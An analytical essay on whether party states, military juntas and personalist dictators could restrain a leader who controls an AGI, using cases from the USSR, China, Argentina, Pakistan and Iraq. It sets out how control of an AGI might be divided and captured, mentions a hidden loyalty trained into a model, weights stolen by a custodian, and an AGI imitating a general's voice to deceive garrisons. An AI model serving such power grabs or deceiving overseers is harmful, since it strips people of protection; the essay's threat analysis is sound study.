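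The Soviet Communist Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies spent months sounding out colleagues and won over the new head of the KGB before calling Khrushchev back from his holiday on the Black Sea. The Presidium confronted him, the Central Committee approved his dismissal, and he retired on a pension. This is the best Soviet example of a party restraining its leader, since nobody arrested him at gunpoint. But it depended on months of private conversations, which an AGI reporting to Khrushchev might well have detected.

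In China, Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, trusted voting even less. He worried that the Gang of Four, a group of radical leaders close to Mao, had too many supporters in the Central Committee, so in October 1976 he had the palace guard arrest them. Torigian chose these struggles partly because the memory of Stalin and Mao should have made party leaders especially keen to share power. He argues that if collective leadership failed even then, it is unlikely to last elsewhere.

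### Why China has several watchdogs

A ruling party has to prevent the police from turning against it, as Beria's colleagues feared he would. The political scientist Minxin Pei describes China's solution in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). He told Parete in *China's Sentinel State* (2024) that a large central agency like the Stasi, the East German secret police, could threaten the ruling party. China spreads the work among several security agencies and gives some of it to universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, which Pei calls distributed surveillance.

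The party coordinates all this through political-legal committees at every level of government. Pei says in Kuo's interview *The Sentinel State* (2024) that no other dictatorship has had such a bureaucracy. The system also needs fewer secret police for its population than East Germany did. The Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 per cent of the population. The same share of China's population would be 8.4 million people, but Pei thinks the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000. He told the China Leadership Monitor that the broadest category of informants may number 9.8 to 15.4 million, most of them unpaid.

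The camera networks follow the same pattern. The Ministry of Public Security runs Skynet, an urban network that only the police can use. Local political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which extends into the countryside and relies partly on cameras that companies and residential communities have paid for. But the police also have full access to Sharp Eyes, so the division is only partial.

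Dividing the police among rival agencies protects the party's leaders from any one police chief. It does much less to protect the other leaders from the general secretary, because the agencies all answer to the party centre, and if he controls the centre he can use each of them against his colleagues. China's system would not necessarily stop a general secretary like Stalin, though it seems well designed to stop a police chief like Beria.

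### Could a party divide an AGI in the same way?

A party could try to give each of the four powers over an AGI to a different body. The table shows one hypothetical arrangement for a state like China.

| Power | Who might hold it | How the leader could get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | A ministry that owns the data centre and soldiers who guard it | Replace the minister and the commander |
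| Instruction | A politburo committee that approves sensitive orders | Have his staff describe an order as routine |
| Training | Two laboratories that check each other's work | Put allies in charge of both |
| Inspection | A party commission that reads the logs | Have the logs pass through his office first |

Suppose the leader has an even chance of getting an ally in charge of any one of the four bodies. If a different group chooses each head, his chance of winning all four is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. If he appoints all four himself, dividing control among them will hardly restrain him. He might not need all four. If the bodies responsible for instruction and inspection were enough to use the AGI secretly against a colleague, his chance would be one in four even with separate appointments.

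Rival agencies are useful to China's leaders partly because they have different staff and sources. If they all used one AGI, they would share its blind spots, and a hidden loyalty trained into it would affect them all. The party could avoid this by giving each agency a model from a different developer, and China has plenty of developers. But the agencies would then have to split the country's advanced chips. A leader worried about the United States could plausibly argue that the country needed one powerful system more than several weaker ones.

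China is already connecting more of its surveillance systems. Weber reports that joint data systems around Beijing and Shanghai now cover regions with 283 million people, more than a fifth of the country's population, and that the party will soon set up a national digital command centre. Senior leaders like such systems because the information doesn't pass through local officials, who may distort it. But cutting out each layer of officials also removes people who could have noticed an improper order or passed on a warning.

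Speed is another reason to centralise. When protests against covid lockdowns began on a Saturday in November 2022, officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and the Politburo did not meet that day. Pei says in Cheung's *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that the authorities lost valuable time, because protests spread if the police don't suppress them within 24 hours. An AGI that could respond without waiting for a meeting would remove this delay, but the Politburo would then discuss the crackdown only after it had happened.

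Weber thinks the party's leaders must choose between entrusting security to AI systems that perhaps nobody fully understands and continuing to rely on people, who make mistakes. Chinese police currently treat AI as an assistant and don't let robots make arrests. A cautious politburo might keep that rule for an AGI, and a party's habit of consultation would probably help most here. Members who disagreed on other issues could still agree not to let a machine arrest people, especially if they might be arrested themselves.

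### Who directs AI in China?

China divides control of AI among party, government and military bodies. The Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee set general policy. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, coordinates research across the government, and the science ministry does its staff work. Other ministries deal with industry, chips and data centres, and the internet regulator reviews chatbots before companies release them to the public. The two security ministries have their own surveillance systems. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, oversees military uses of AI.

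China has not divided the four powers, even though companies still hold its leading models. Xi Jinping heads the party and chairs the Military Commission, and his ally heads the science commission. Kaire sees a clear push under Xi to centralise control of AI, with the state promoting firms that share his priorities and disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. A company that held the model would find it hard to refuse him.

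A state-held AGI could strengthen either the party's institutions or Xi. If the science commission ran it for the Politburo, and the ministries and the army could each inspect it, several powerful people would know what it was doing. Far fewer people would know if the Military Commission took it over for national security reasons. Nobody outside the leadership can say which is more likely, and the published structure reveals little about who would win an argument over access.

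### Has Xi's rule become personalist?

The case for calling Xi a personalist ruler has become much stronger since he took power in 2012. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 he began a third term as general secretary. The party had never formally limited terms in that more important post, but his predecessor had stepped down after ten years and many people expected Xi to do the same. Because Xi no longer has an expected departure date, his rivals have less reason to wait.

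Xi's long rule also changes who sits in the leadership. Pei told Cheung that earlier leaders mostly promoted people they had worked with, while Xi now has to choose from a younger generation he barely knows. These officials owe him their promotions but may have few ties to one another. Pei adds that senior officials in the central government are not allowed to socialise, and that the party's denunciations of disgraced officials sometimes mention "unauthorized organizational activities", which he suspects means forming a network. An AGI that monitored officials' contacts would make that charge much easier to bring.

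The purges of senior officers are even stronger evidence. In October 2025 the party expelled nine of them, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. The commission had seven members when its term began in 2022, but by the end of January 2026 only Xi and one general remained. Geddes and colleagues treat the jailing of officers as a sign of personalist rule, and by that standard Xi looks more like a personalist ruler than his recent predecessors.

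The purges could also be a sign that Xi feels insecure. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi, and that his authority within the party is among the things that might worry him. Even if fear explains the purges, they have left fewer senior officers who could act as Zhukov did, for Xi or against him. A rule that the Military Commission must approve the use of an AGI would do little to restrain Xi if the only other member were a man he could dismiss.

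China still differs from a purely personalist regime because Xi governs through party committees that reach into villages, companies and universities, and any successor would inherit those committees. But the restraints on the leader that Xi has weakened may never have been very strong. Torigian finds that Deng Xiaoping had no interest in sharing power, although scholars usually describe China under Deng as a model of collective leadership, and quotes a party elder who called him "half a Mao Zedong".

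Xi has removed most of the party's limits on succession and has great power over careers and the army. Meetings, the party's fourth kind of control, continue, but disagreeing with him at them is risky. The party could probably still stop a minister or a general from taking over an AGI. It seems much less able to stop Xi, and there is little evidence of a strong restraint on him in 2026.

### Protection for insiders and for the public

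Even a party that could restrain its leader might not want to limit what he did to the public. The clearest example is Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from many sources to pick out supposed security threats. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the platform as one of the two most centralised of the six AI systems it compares.

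The platform collects biometric and medical records, utility use, locations and digital communications, and draws on a database of second-hand cars. Officials can report residents for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Cameras connected to the system use software designed to detect Uyghurs. Yet the rules for deciding whom to detain are fairly simple, according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues reviewed. The state didn't need an AGI, or even an especially capable AI, to detain people on a massive scale.

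The party's committees did not prevent any of this, and they are part of the organisation that carried it out. A Politburo member had little reason to fear that the platform would be used against him, since it searched for Uyghurs, mosque donors and other people far from the leadership. Sania and colleagues argue that centralised systems are well suited to such uses because fewer institutions can veto them. Their evidence comes from public sources, which reveal little about oversight in Xinjiang, so some officials may have objected privately.

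They also found features that enable repression in systems used by democracies, so party states are not the only governments that can misuse AI. However, Amsterdam scrapped a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias. Outside evaluators had tested the system, and the city had published the results of its trial. The authorities in Xinjiang have not published any trial results for their platform. If a party let only its own members inspect an AGI, it might protect them from the system but leave everyone else unable to prove what the system had done.

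Insiders' fears can sometimes help the public. After Stalin's death, his heirs wanted to ensure that nobody could terrorise them again, and they competed for popularity. Beria himself banned torture in April 1953 and proposed ending limits on where citizens could live. But the leaders could easily take back such concessions. In December 1956 they sent party organisations a letter demanding an end to anti-Soviet activity, which disappointed people who had hoped for a freer era.

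Protests in China have continued despite surveillance. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution because censorship doesn't remove these grievances. In 2022, many of the lockdown protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some criticised the central leadership directly. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province joined night-time bicycle rides to another city, and the crowds surprised officials who had been watching the students for weeks.

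These protests do not prove that the party restrains itself. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests that nobody can count. The authorities have also long tolerated complaints about local officials, because such complaints direct anger away from Beijing. A national AGI might make it harder to deflect anger this way, since people would reasonably assume that the central leaders knew about the abuses and had chosen not to act.

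Shortages of people and money do much to limit repression in China now. Law (2026) explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that censorship systems still need human reviewers for doubtful cases, partly because people who fear the censors write less of what the AI needs to learn from. He cites an estimate that China spent about 1,330 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, around 12 per cent more than its official military budget. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of domestic security spending, and many are short of money.

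Pei estimates that the two main watch lists cover slightly under 1 per cent of the population, and he thinks adding another 1 per cent could overwhelm the system. An AGI might raise that limit a great deal, since it could monitor many more people without more informants or analysts.

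## Would a military junta restrain the use of AGI?

Most autocrats hold on to power for as long as they can, but juntas often give it up. Geddes argues that this is because most professional soldiers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces than about anything else, though their policy preferences vary unpredictably from country to country. They want discipline, unity, good equipment and promotions free from political interference, and they most fear a civil war in which one part of the army fights another. A junta might therefore stop its leader from using an AGI in ways that would divide the officers, and tolerate almost any other use.

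### The cost of a divided army

Geddes describes a coup as a game between two factions of officers, a majority that would rather stay in the barracks and a minority that would rather take power. Her illustrative pay-offs are as follows.

| Outcome | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays in the barracks | 5 | 4 |
| Everyone takes power together | 4 | 5 |
| The minority tries alone and fails | 3 | −20 |
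| The majority takes power and the minority resists | 0 | −10 |

Each faction does better by going along with the other than by acting alone. Officers already in government face the same choice. If they quarrel badly over the economy or over who should be the next president, some will want to leave office to avoid a fight, and most of the others will follow whichever faction makes the first convincing move.

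An AGI might tempt the minority to act alone. Suppose it gave them a chance *p* of success, and that success was worth 5 to them, as much as ruling together. They would gain by trying only if

5*p* − 20(1 − *p*) ≥ 4

which requires a 96 per cent chance of success. If ruling alone were worth 10, they would still need 80 per cent. Few officers would have that much confidence in a system that nobody had ever used in a coup.

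Deception might work better than force. In 1981 a group of Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid, expecting the rest of the army to join them. Geddes thinks most of it would have joined if King Juan Carlos had not immediately telephoned the senior commanders to say that he would resist. His calls also gave each commander a good idea of what the others would do. One of the plotters said afterwards that next time they should cut the king's telephone line. An AGI that ran the army's communications could block such calls, or imitate a general's voice and convince each garrison that the others had already joined. Officers who valued unity would have good reason to keep a way of reaching one another that did not depend on the AGI.

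Juntas seem fragile. Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, found that the military regimes that had ended by 2000 lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 15 for personalist regimes and nearly 24 for single-party ones. She left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military, so the true average for juntas is even lower.

Juntas also leave more peacefully than other autocracies. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) reports that, among regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010, opponents forced out about 43 per cent of military regimes, 64 per cent of dominant-party regimes and more than 90 per cent of personalist ones. Nearly 62 per cent of the military regimes gave way to democracy. Their members ran in only 19 per cent of the elections that ended military rule, while ruling parties ran in 83 per cent of the elections that ended dominant-party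 rule.

### Do officers really want to leave?

Magaloni argues that military dictators, like all others, want to stay in office and take as much from it as they can. In her theory, military regimes are less stable because they are worse than parties at making credible promises of future rewards, so an officer passed over by a junta has less reason to wait for them than a party member does.

Both theories predict that juntas will be short-lived, so the average lifespans can't show which is right. The peaceful exits fit Geddes's theory better, though a general who expected a coup might also leave quietly. The political scientist Alexandre Debs argues for a third explanation, that military dictators step down when democracy offers them a safer future. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* summarises his work, including his examples from Lesotho,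 Uruguay and Haiti.

The three explanations imply different behavior by a junta with an AGI. If Geddes is right, officers would shelve the system, or leave office, once quarrels over it threatened to split them. If Magaloni is right, an AGI could prolong military rule by making promises more credible. The officers might, for example, train it to stop obeying a president on the day his term ended, provided he couldn't have it retrained first. If Debs is right, the officers would worry about what the next government could do with it. Geddes notes that prosecutions for human rights abuses have been rare soon after military rule ends, but an AGI could search the army's files for evidence in a few days.

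Officers usually keep their weapons after leaving office, which also helps to protect them. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that police forces are too small to stop an uprising of tens of thousands, so rulers need the army as a last resort. Armies use this dependence to demand privileges, such as the businesses the Egyptian and Syrian armed forces run. After Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, Egypt's generals proposed constitutional principles that would have given them sole control of the military budget and a veto over any law affecting the armed forces.

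An AGI with capable robots could destroy that bargaining power. A civilian government that inherited one could cut the army's budget without worrying about who would defend it from a mob. Officers who foresaw this might refuse to leave office, or refuse to build the robots. They might also keep control of the AGI when they returned to the barracks. This seems the most likely choice, because it would let them give up governing while keeping their strongest means of influence. The elected government that replaced them would then not control the country's AGI.

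### Fewer officers and fewer civilians

Officers want modern weapons, so most would probably welcome an AGI at first. They might change their minds when it began to replace them. A general could command a robot force with very few captains and majors. The rest would lose their careers, but they would still command troops during the transition. The promise of a return to the barracks would also mean little to officers whose jobs there no longer existed.

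Who commanded the robots would also matter. Geddes and colleagues list grievances that scholars have cited as reasons for coups, including workers' militias, political interference with promotions and the presidential guard's nicer uniforms. Officers dislike any armed force outside their chain of command. A president who placed a robot guard under his own office would give them a familiar reason to remove him, at least while they still could.

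An AGI would threaten the position of civilian experts too. Early scholars of military rule doubted that soldiers could run a modern economy, and many juntas have relied on civilian administrators and economists. Economic trouble endangers a junta because officers disagree about how to respond, and that disagreement can lead them to give up power. An AGI that gave good economic advice could prevent some of these crises. It would also let a junta do without civilians who might resign or insist on elections.

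Even a junta with excellent forecasts would have to decide whether to cut fuel subsidies or the navy's budget. It would also need civilian support. Geddes and colleagues report that regimes whose military leaders later created a party survived on average three times as long as those without one. An AGI could more easily replace an economist at the finance ministry than a party with members in every town.

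### Repression without soldiers

Concern for unity might even encourage a junta to use an AGI against the public. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the junta first left the treatment of opponents to the officers who ran each region. Some killed many suspected leftists, while others followed the old democratic laws, treated prisoners humanely and resisted a mission that Pinochet had sent to impose a harder line. According to Geddes and colleagues, the junta then put a central security service in charge of repression, partly because it could not control its regional commanders and partly because their disagreement threatened the army's unity.

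An AGI would appeal to a junta for the same reasons. It would apply one policy everywhere and spare regular soldiers a task that most officers dislike and fear their men will refuse. But it would also bypass the humane commanders, who saved lives because the junta had to work through them. Chile's officers had reason to regret the change, since Pinochet used the new service to monitor the military.

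Christian Davenport, cited by Geddes and colleagues, found that military regimes are less likely than personalist ones to restrict civil liberties but kill, torture and imprison people at about the same rate as other autocracies. His data cover a fairly short period, and other studies define military rule differently.

### Argentina's three-way division of power

Argentina's officers worked hard to stop one man from taking over. Geddes writes that the factions spent months negotiating how to share power before the coup of March 1976. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that had authority over the president. The three services divided the ministries and provinces among themselves, and each supplied three of the nine officers on a commission that reviewed new laws.

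The arrangement restrained the president. Jorge Videla, the first to hold the post, tried to back out of the agreement to rotate it, but senior officers never completely lost the power to choose who governed. However, the arrangement's rules were so cumbersome that at times the government could hardly make decisions.

Sharing power among the three services in Argentina's junta did not keep them from hurting civilians. Most military dictatorships leave repression to specialised agencies, but Argentina's spread it across many units and officers. The navy ran its own secret prison at its mechanics' school in Buenos Aires, and its commander, Emilio Massera, exploited the prisoners' labour for his political ambitions. Sharing power meant that several organisations kidnapped people, and none of them had much interest in stopping the others.

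A junta organised like Argentina's could share one AGI and require all three services to approve its important tasks. If each service independently rejected a fifth of proposals, 51 per cent would pass. Requiring approval from only two services would raise that to 90 per cent, but two services could then use the AGI against the third. Each service might therefore want its own AGI.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which some members of a ruling group can eliminate the others if they are stronger, and nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on his allies afterwards. In this model, three rivals are stable as long as none is stronger than the other two combined. If two joined forces to remove the third, the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join.

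The table applies the model to three services with invented strengths. In this example, an AGI adds 3 to the strength of any service that has one.

| Who has an AGI | Army | Navy | Air force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 4 | 3 | Stable |
| Army | 8 | 4 | 3 | The army can remove both others |
| Navy | 5 | 7 | 3 | Stable |
| Air force | 5 | 4 | 6 | Stable |
| All three | 8 | 7 | 6 | Stable |

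On these numbers, the junta could safely give a modest AGI to either of its weaker services but not to the army. If the AGI added 7 instead of 3, any service that had it alone could remove the other two. Each service would then have to match its rivals or stop them from building an AGI, and one that was falling behind might deploy its system before testing it properly.

The officers could instead create a separate AGI command as a fourth service. Gehlbach and colleagues give an example with four members whose strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest could defeat any two of the others but not all three, so those three unite and remove him. The three existing services would probably do the same to an AGI command with a strength of 10. Once its strength passed 12, it could remove all three of them, so they would have to act before then. The model treats each service as a single person, but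 real services have factions, some of which might side with the new command.

### Pakistan's nuclear command

Pakistan shows how soldiers can hold a decisive technology without formally running the government. Its generals and politicians have long tested how far they could push each other, which Svolik calls brinkmanship. In 1998 the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a National Security Council that would have given the army a permanent role in policy. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had recently won a landslide, forced him to resign. A year later, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf overthrew him.

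Musharraf's government set up the National Command Authority in 2000 to control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Its members are senior ministers and the heads of the armed forces, and the prime minister now chairs it. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, guards the nuclear sites, vets the people who work there and manages the arsenal from day to day. Army officers have always run the division. If Pakistan controlled an AGI in the same way, civilians would formally share the power to instruct it, while soldiers would possess it and do most of the inspection.

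The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the constitution, which parliament passed in November 2025, changed the military side of this arrangement. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which was open to officers from any service, although army generals had held it since the late 1990s. The army chief now also serves as chief of defence forces, above the navy and air force. The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The army chief, Asim Munir, was already a field marshal, and officers of that rank now keep it for life unless they are stripped of it through the procedure for impeaching a president.

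The amendment made it less likely that a senior officer outside the army chief's control could object to the chief's actions, though it kept the National Command Authority and left the prime minister as its chair. A similar reform of AGI control could leave the civilian committee unchanged and still remove the one general able to tell it that something was wrong.

Military custody has not always kept Pakistan's nuclear technology secure. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the main uranium enrichment laboratory, sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and confessed on television in 2004. How much senior officers knew is still disputed. Khan's customers needed years and large factories to use what they bought, whereas an AGI's custodian could sell a copy of its weights to a buyer who already had the chips to run it.

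Pakistan is not a junta, since it has an elected parliament and a civilian prime minister. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, meaning it holds multiparty elections but doesn't meet democratic standards. It now looks closest to what Geddes and colleagues, whose data end in 2010, call an indirect military regime, because the army has great influence over security policy and who can govern. Munir's growing authority over the other services could also be a step towards personal rule.

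### Could a junta get an AGI?

No military regime today looks able to build an AGI. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and has since lost large parts of the country in a civil war. The country's cities suffer long power cuts, and many skilled young people have left, some of them to avoid conscription. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are also ruled by military officers, and none of the four countries has a leading AI developer or a large supply of advanced chips.

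A junta that could not build its own AGI would have to download an open model, which would still require imported chips and engineers, or buy or rent a system from a foreign company. The supplier could cut off a rented system, and it would also affect the balance of power among the officers. If it dealt only with the president's office, the other officers might not know what the president had ordered. It could instead refuse to act, or to retrain the system, unless the army, navy and air force all agreed. This rule could be more credible than the officers' promises to one another, because the president could not arrest a foreign company's engineers abroad. The officers would still have to trust the company to refuse a large payment from one of them.

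Officers who relied on a foreign supplier's AGI would have to trust the supplier's government as well. Foreign powers sometimes rescue rulers they prefer, as Saudi Arabia did in 2011 when it sent 1,200 troops to help Bahrain's monarchy survive an uprising. A government that could cut off the AGI, or tell its favourite general what his rivals had asked the AGI to do, might keep him in power without sending troops. Armies already rely on foreign suppliers for aircraft and spare parts, but those suppliers do not normally learn which colonels are talking to each other, as an AGI's supplier might.

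Officers who feared relying on one supplier could use two. If the army used a Chinese system and the navy an American one, neither foreign government could disarm the whole junta. But each government could still upgrade its own client's system, and the services would then be competing with resources that none of them controlled.

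## Would anything restrain one-man rule with AGI?

A ruler who answers to neither a party nor an officer corps still needs armed people around him, and any of them might turn on him. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that stop a ruler's own forces from removing him. He would probably use the same methods to protect an AGI, so past coup-proofing offers some guidance on who would get access to it and what might go wrong.

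### How lone rulers protect themselves

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. All three governments put relatives or members of a trusted tribe or sect in the posts from which someone could launch a coup. They kept a second army alongside the regular one and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army and spent heavily on all these measures. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Assad, who took power in the last of them, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

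According to Quinlivan, the second army has to be near the capital, well armed and outside the defence ministry's chain of command. It need not be able to win a civil war. Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard was little more than a brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. While sending it to the front, Saddam returned one of its units to Baghdad to protect the regime.

Some rulers also often replace their senior officials. Sékou Touré, who ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984, had no defence minister for more than half of that time, and the men he appointed lasted less than three years on average.

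A ruler's trusted group is usually too small to control a country alone. Quinlivan estimates that policing a peaceful population takes about two officers per thousand people, while suppressing a violent one may take 20. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, and about 14 per cent of Iraqis were men aged 20 to 39, so the tribe had roughly one man of that age for every 7,000 Iraqis. Saddam therefore had to recruit from other tribes and keep their sheikhs content.

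An AGI with capable robots would remove that limit. In a country of 20 million, a tribe of the same relative size would have about 2,800 men of that age, far too few to police the country but plenty to guard a data centre. The ruler could then stop bargaining with everyone else.

### Does coup-proofing work?

Rival security forces make coups less likely to succeed, but may not make them rarer. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) summarises her research on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coups failed more often against rulers who had armed units outside the army's command. But these units also angered regular soldiers, which could provoke new attempts, and made attempts more likely to become civil wars. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that creating a new force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Rival forces defeated coups mainly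 because some soldiers had reason to fight the plotters.

*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell 2012) found instead that such measures do deter attempts. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. In Powell's data, rulers with more paramilitary troops relative to regular soldiers faced fewer coups, but the number of separate forces made no difference. Another study found that attempts were most common where rulers had divided their forces either very little or a great deal. Rulers who fear a coup are also the most likely to create rival forces, so it is hard to tell how much those forces cause the attempts that follow.

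The damage coup-proofing does to the military is clearer. An army whose officers are promoted for loyalty, change posts often and can't train with other units will find it hard to overthrow the ruler, but also hard to fight a war. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it does on the battlefield, and Sudduth reports that their data support this. Narang and Talmadge find in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that coup-proofing regimes appear substantially less likely to win wars, even after allowing for regime type and material strength.

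The same habits could damage an AGI programme. If the ruler barred the model's trainers from talking to its security staff, each group might miss a fault that the other could have explained.

A ruler with a weakened army also has a special reason to want an AGI. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* presents evidence that such rulers make up for their weakness by seeking alliances or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An AGI could serve the same purpose, especially if it could plan operations that their generals could not.

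An AGI might even let a lone ruler rebuild his army. Sudduth contrasts Saddam, who feared coups and kept purging his officers, with the leaders of North Vietnam, who had little fear of a coup and relaxed their political control over the military. If the AGI reliably protected him, a lone ruler might start promoting the able generals he would once have dismissed. His neighbours could then no longer rely on his army being weak.

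### Whom would he trust with the AGI?

A ruler may want relatives to control the AGI because they usually fall with him, but even relatives can defect. Saddam Hussein married two of his daughters to important officials, a pair of brothers who both fled to Jordan in 1995. One of them, Hussein Kamel, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and told United Nations inspectors about them. The brothers returned to Iraq the following year, and their own relatives killed them within days. A son-in-law who fled with an AGI's weights would take the system itself, not just knowledge of it.

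Few ruling families include many AI engineers. A ruler's son could hold the passwords, but he would need specialists to tell him what a retraining run had done. He might also want to take power while his father still ruled.

Splitting access among rivals would probably have the effects that De Bruin found for armies. Suppose any custodian has a 5 per cent chance each year of turning on the ruler, and a single custodian in full control would always succeed. If the ruler instead gives three rival teams a copy each, the chance that at least one will turn on him in a given year is about 14 per cent. If the other teams defeat four out of five attempts, his yearly risk of overthrow falls from 5 per cent to just under 3 per cent. But he faces nearly three times as many attempts, and they could be very destructive with an AGI on each side.

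Rival teams would also need comparable resources. Saddam's party militia, the Popular Army, had perhaps 650,000 members at one point in the war with Iran, but it was poorly trained and often collapsed under attack. Similarly, a team with only a few old chips would deter nobody. Speed also matters, because tanks may take hours to reach a palace, while an AGI might disable the other teams' computers in minutes.

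Trusting one custodian avoids these rivalries, but only if the ruler can find the right person. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which a dictator's right-hand man may try to replace him. The model predicts that a ruler will go without a deputy when he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a struggle with one, or when power is so valuable that any deputy would be tempted to seize it. Idi Amin, for example, had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very able ruler, such as Turkey's Kemal Atatürk, can risk a deputy as talented as İsmet İnönü.

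An AGI would make power more valuable, so the model implies that more rulers would behave like Amin. But a ruler who tried to retrain an AGI himself might break it, whereas Amin could run a defence ministry badly and still have an army. Until the AGI could maintain itself, the ruler would need at least one technical deputy. He would naturally choose someone like Molotov, but a mediocre engineer might not notice that somebody else had tampered with the AGI.

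Replacing the custodian every couple of years, as Touré did with his ministers, would stop anyone from building a following, but a growing number of dismissed custodians would know how the system worked.

### What happens to rulers who fall

Personalist leaders have unusually good reasons to fear removal. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of those ousted faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of ousted leaders in dominant-party regimes. Monarchs and military rulers fell in between. When a politburo removes a leader, his former allies usually decide what happens to him, but a personalist leader's regime tends to fall with him, which leaves that decision to his enemies.

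Even if a democracy replaces the regime, a personalist ruler has only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding all three punishments, compared with 80 per cent for a party leader. If a new autocracy takes over, the personalist ruler's chance drops to 16 per cent and the party leader's to 36 per cent. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is because a personalist ruler has no strong party or professional army that could outlast the regime and enforce a promise of immunity.

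These odds raise the value to him of an AGI that could keep him in office. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 10, a safe retirement at 5 and punishment at −10. With a 69 per cent risk of punishment, losing office is worth about −5.4 to him, so an AGI that saved him from otherwise certain removal would be worth 15.4. For a party leader with a 37 per cent risk, the same AGI would be worth 10.6. The party leader would value the AGI as highly only if he were about one and a half times as likely as the one-man ruler to lose office, which is quite possible where his colleagues are strong.

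An AGI could also make it harder to persuade a dictator to leave. Geddes and colleagues think outsiders trying to end a violent conflict would probably have to offer a personalist ruler safe exile. A ruler who believed his AGI could defeat the opposition would have little reason to accept, especially if he feared that his hosts would later hand him over.

### Would an AGI change personalist rule least?

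Arguably, an AGI would make less difference to a lone ruler than to other autocrats. He can already choose and dismiss his colleagues, and they rarely manage to overthrow him. As in the earlier bargaining example, a ruler gains little by weakening colleagues who are already weak. By this reasoning, an AGI would change party states and juntas most, since it might turn a constrained leader into a personalist one.

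But a lone ruler also depends on people outside his inner circle. Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria's coup-proofed state in 2000, and no insider overthrew him in 24 years. When rebels advanced in late 2024, many of his soldiers abandoned their posts, and he fled to Moscow within two weeks. A robot army would not have deserted over low pay or a cause that seemed hopeless, and might have kept him in power.

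Which view is right depends mainly on what the AGI can do. If it only reads messages and gives advice, a personalist ruler would probably gain less from it than a general secretary with a strong politburo. If it can also fight and police, the personalist ruler no longer needs the soldiers and police whose desertion could bring him down. This second case would change more for the public, since personalist rulers seldom leave office unless someone forces them out. He would still grow old, and the people who run the AGI could still betray him.

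### After the ruler dies

A dictator's death ends his personal rule, but his regime usually survives. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* describes Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact the following year in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. After other changes of leader, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Insiders who supported a ruler until his death usually want to keep their positions, so they have reason to agree on a successor quickly.

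Lone rulers leave less stable regimes behind. Highly personalised dictatorships survived most of these deaths, but they collapsed after 22 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for dictatorships with stronger institutions. A party, a politically active army or a royal family can settle the succession, while a lone ruler's friends may have no agreed way to do so.

When a dictator dies, his policies are less secure than his regime. When Islam Karimov died in 2016, Uzbekistan's elite passed over the Senate chairman, whom the constitution named as interim president, and chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. He kept the autocracy but freed some political prisoners and reopened borders with neighbouring countries.

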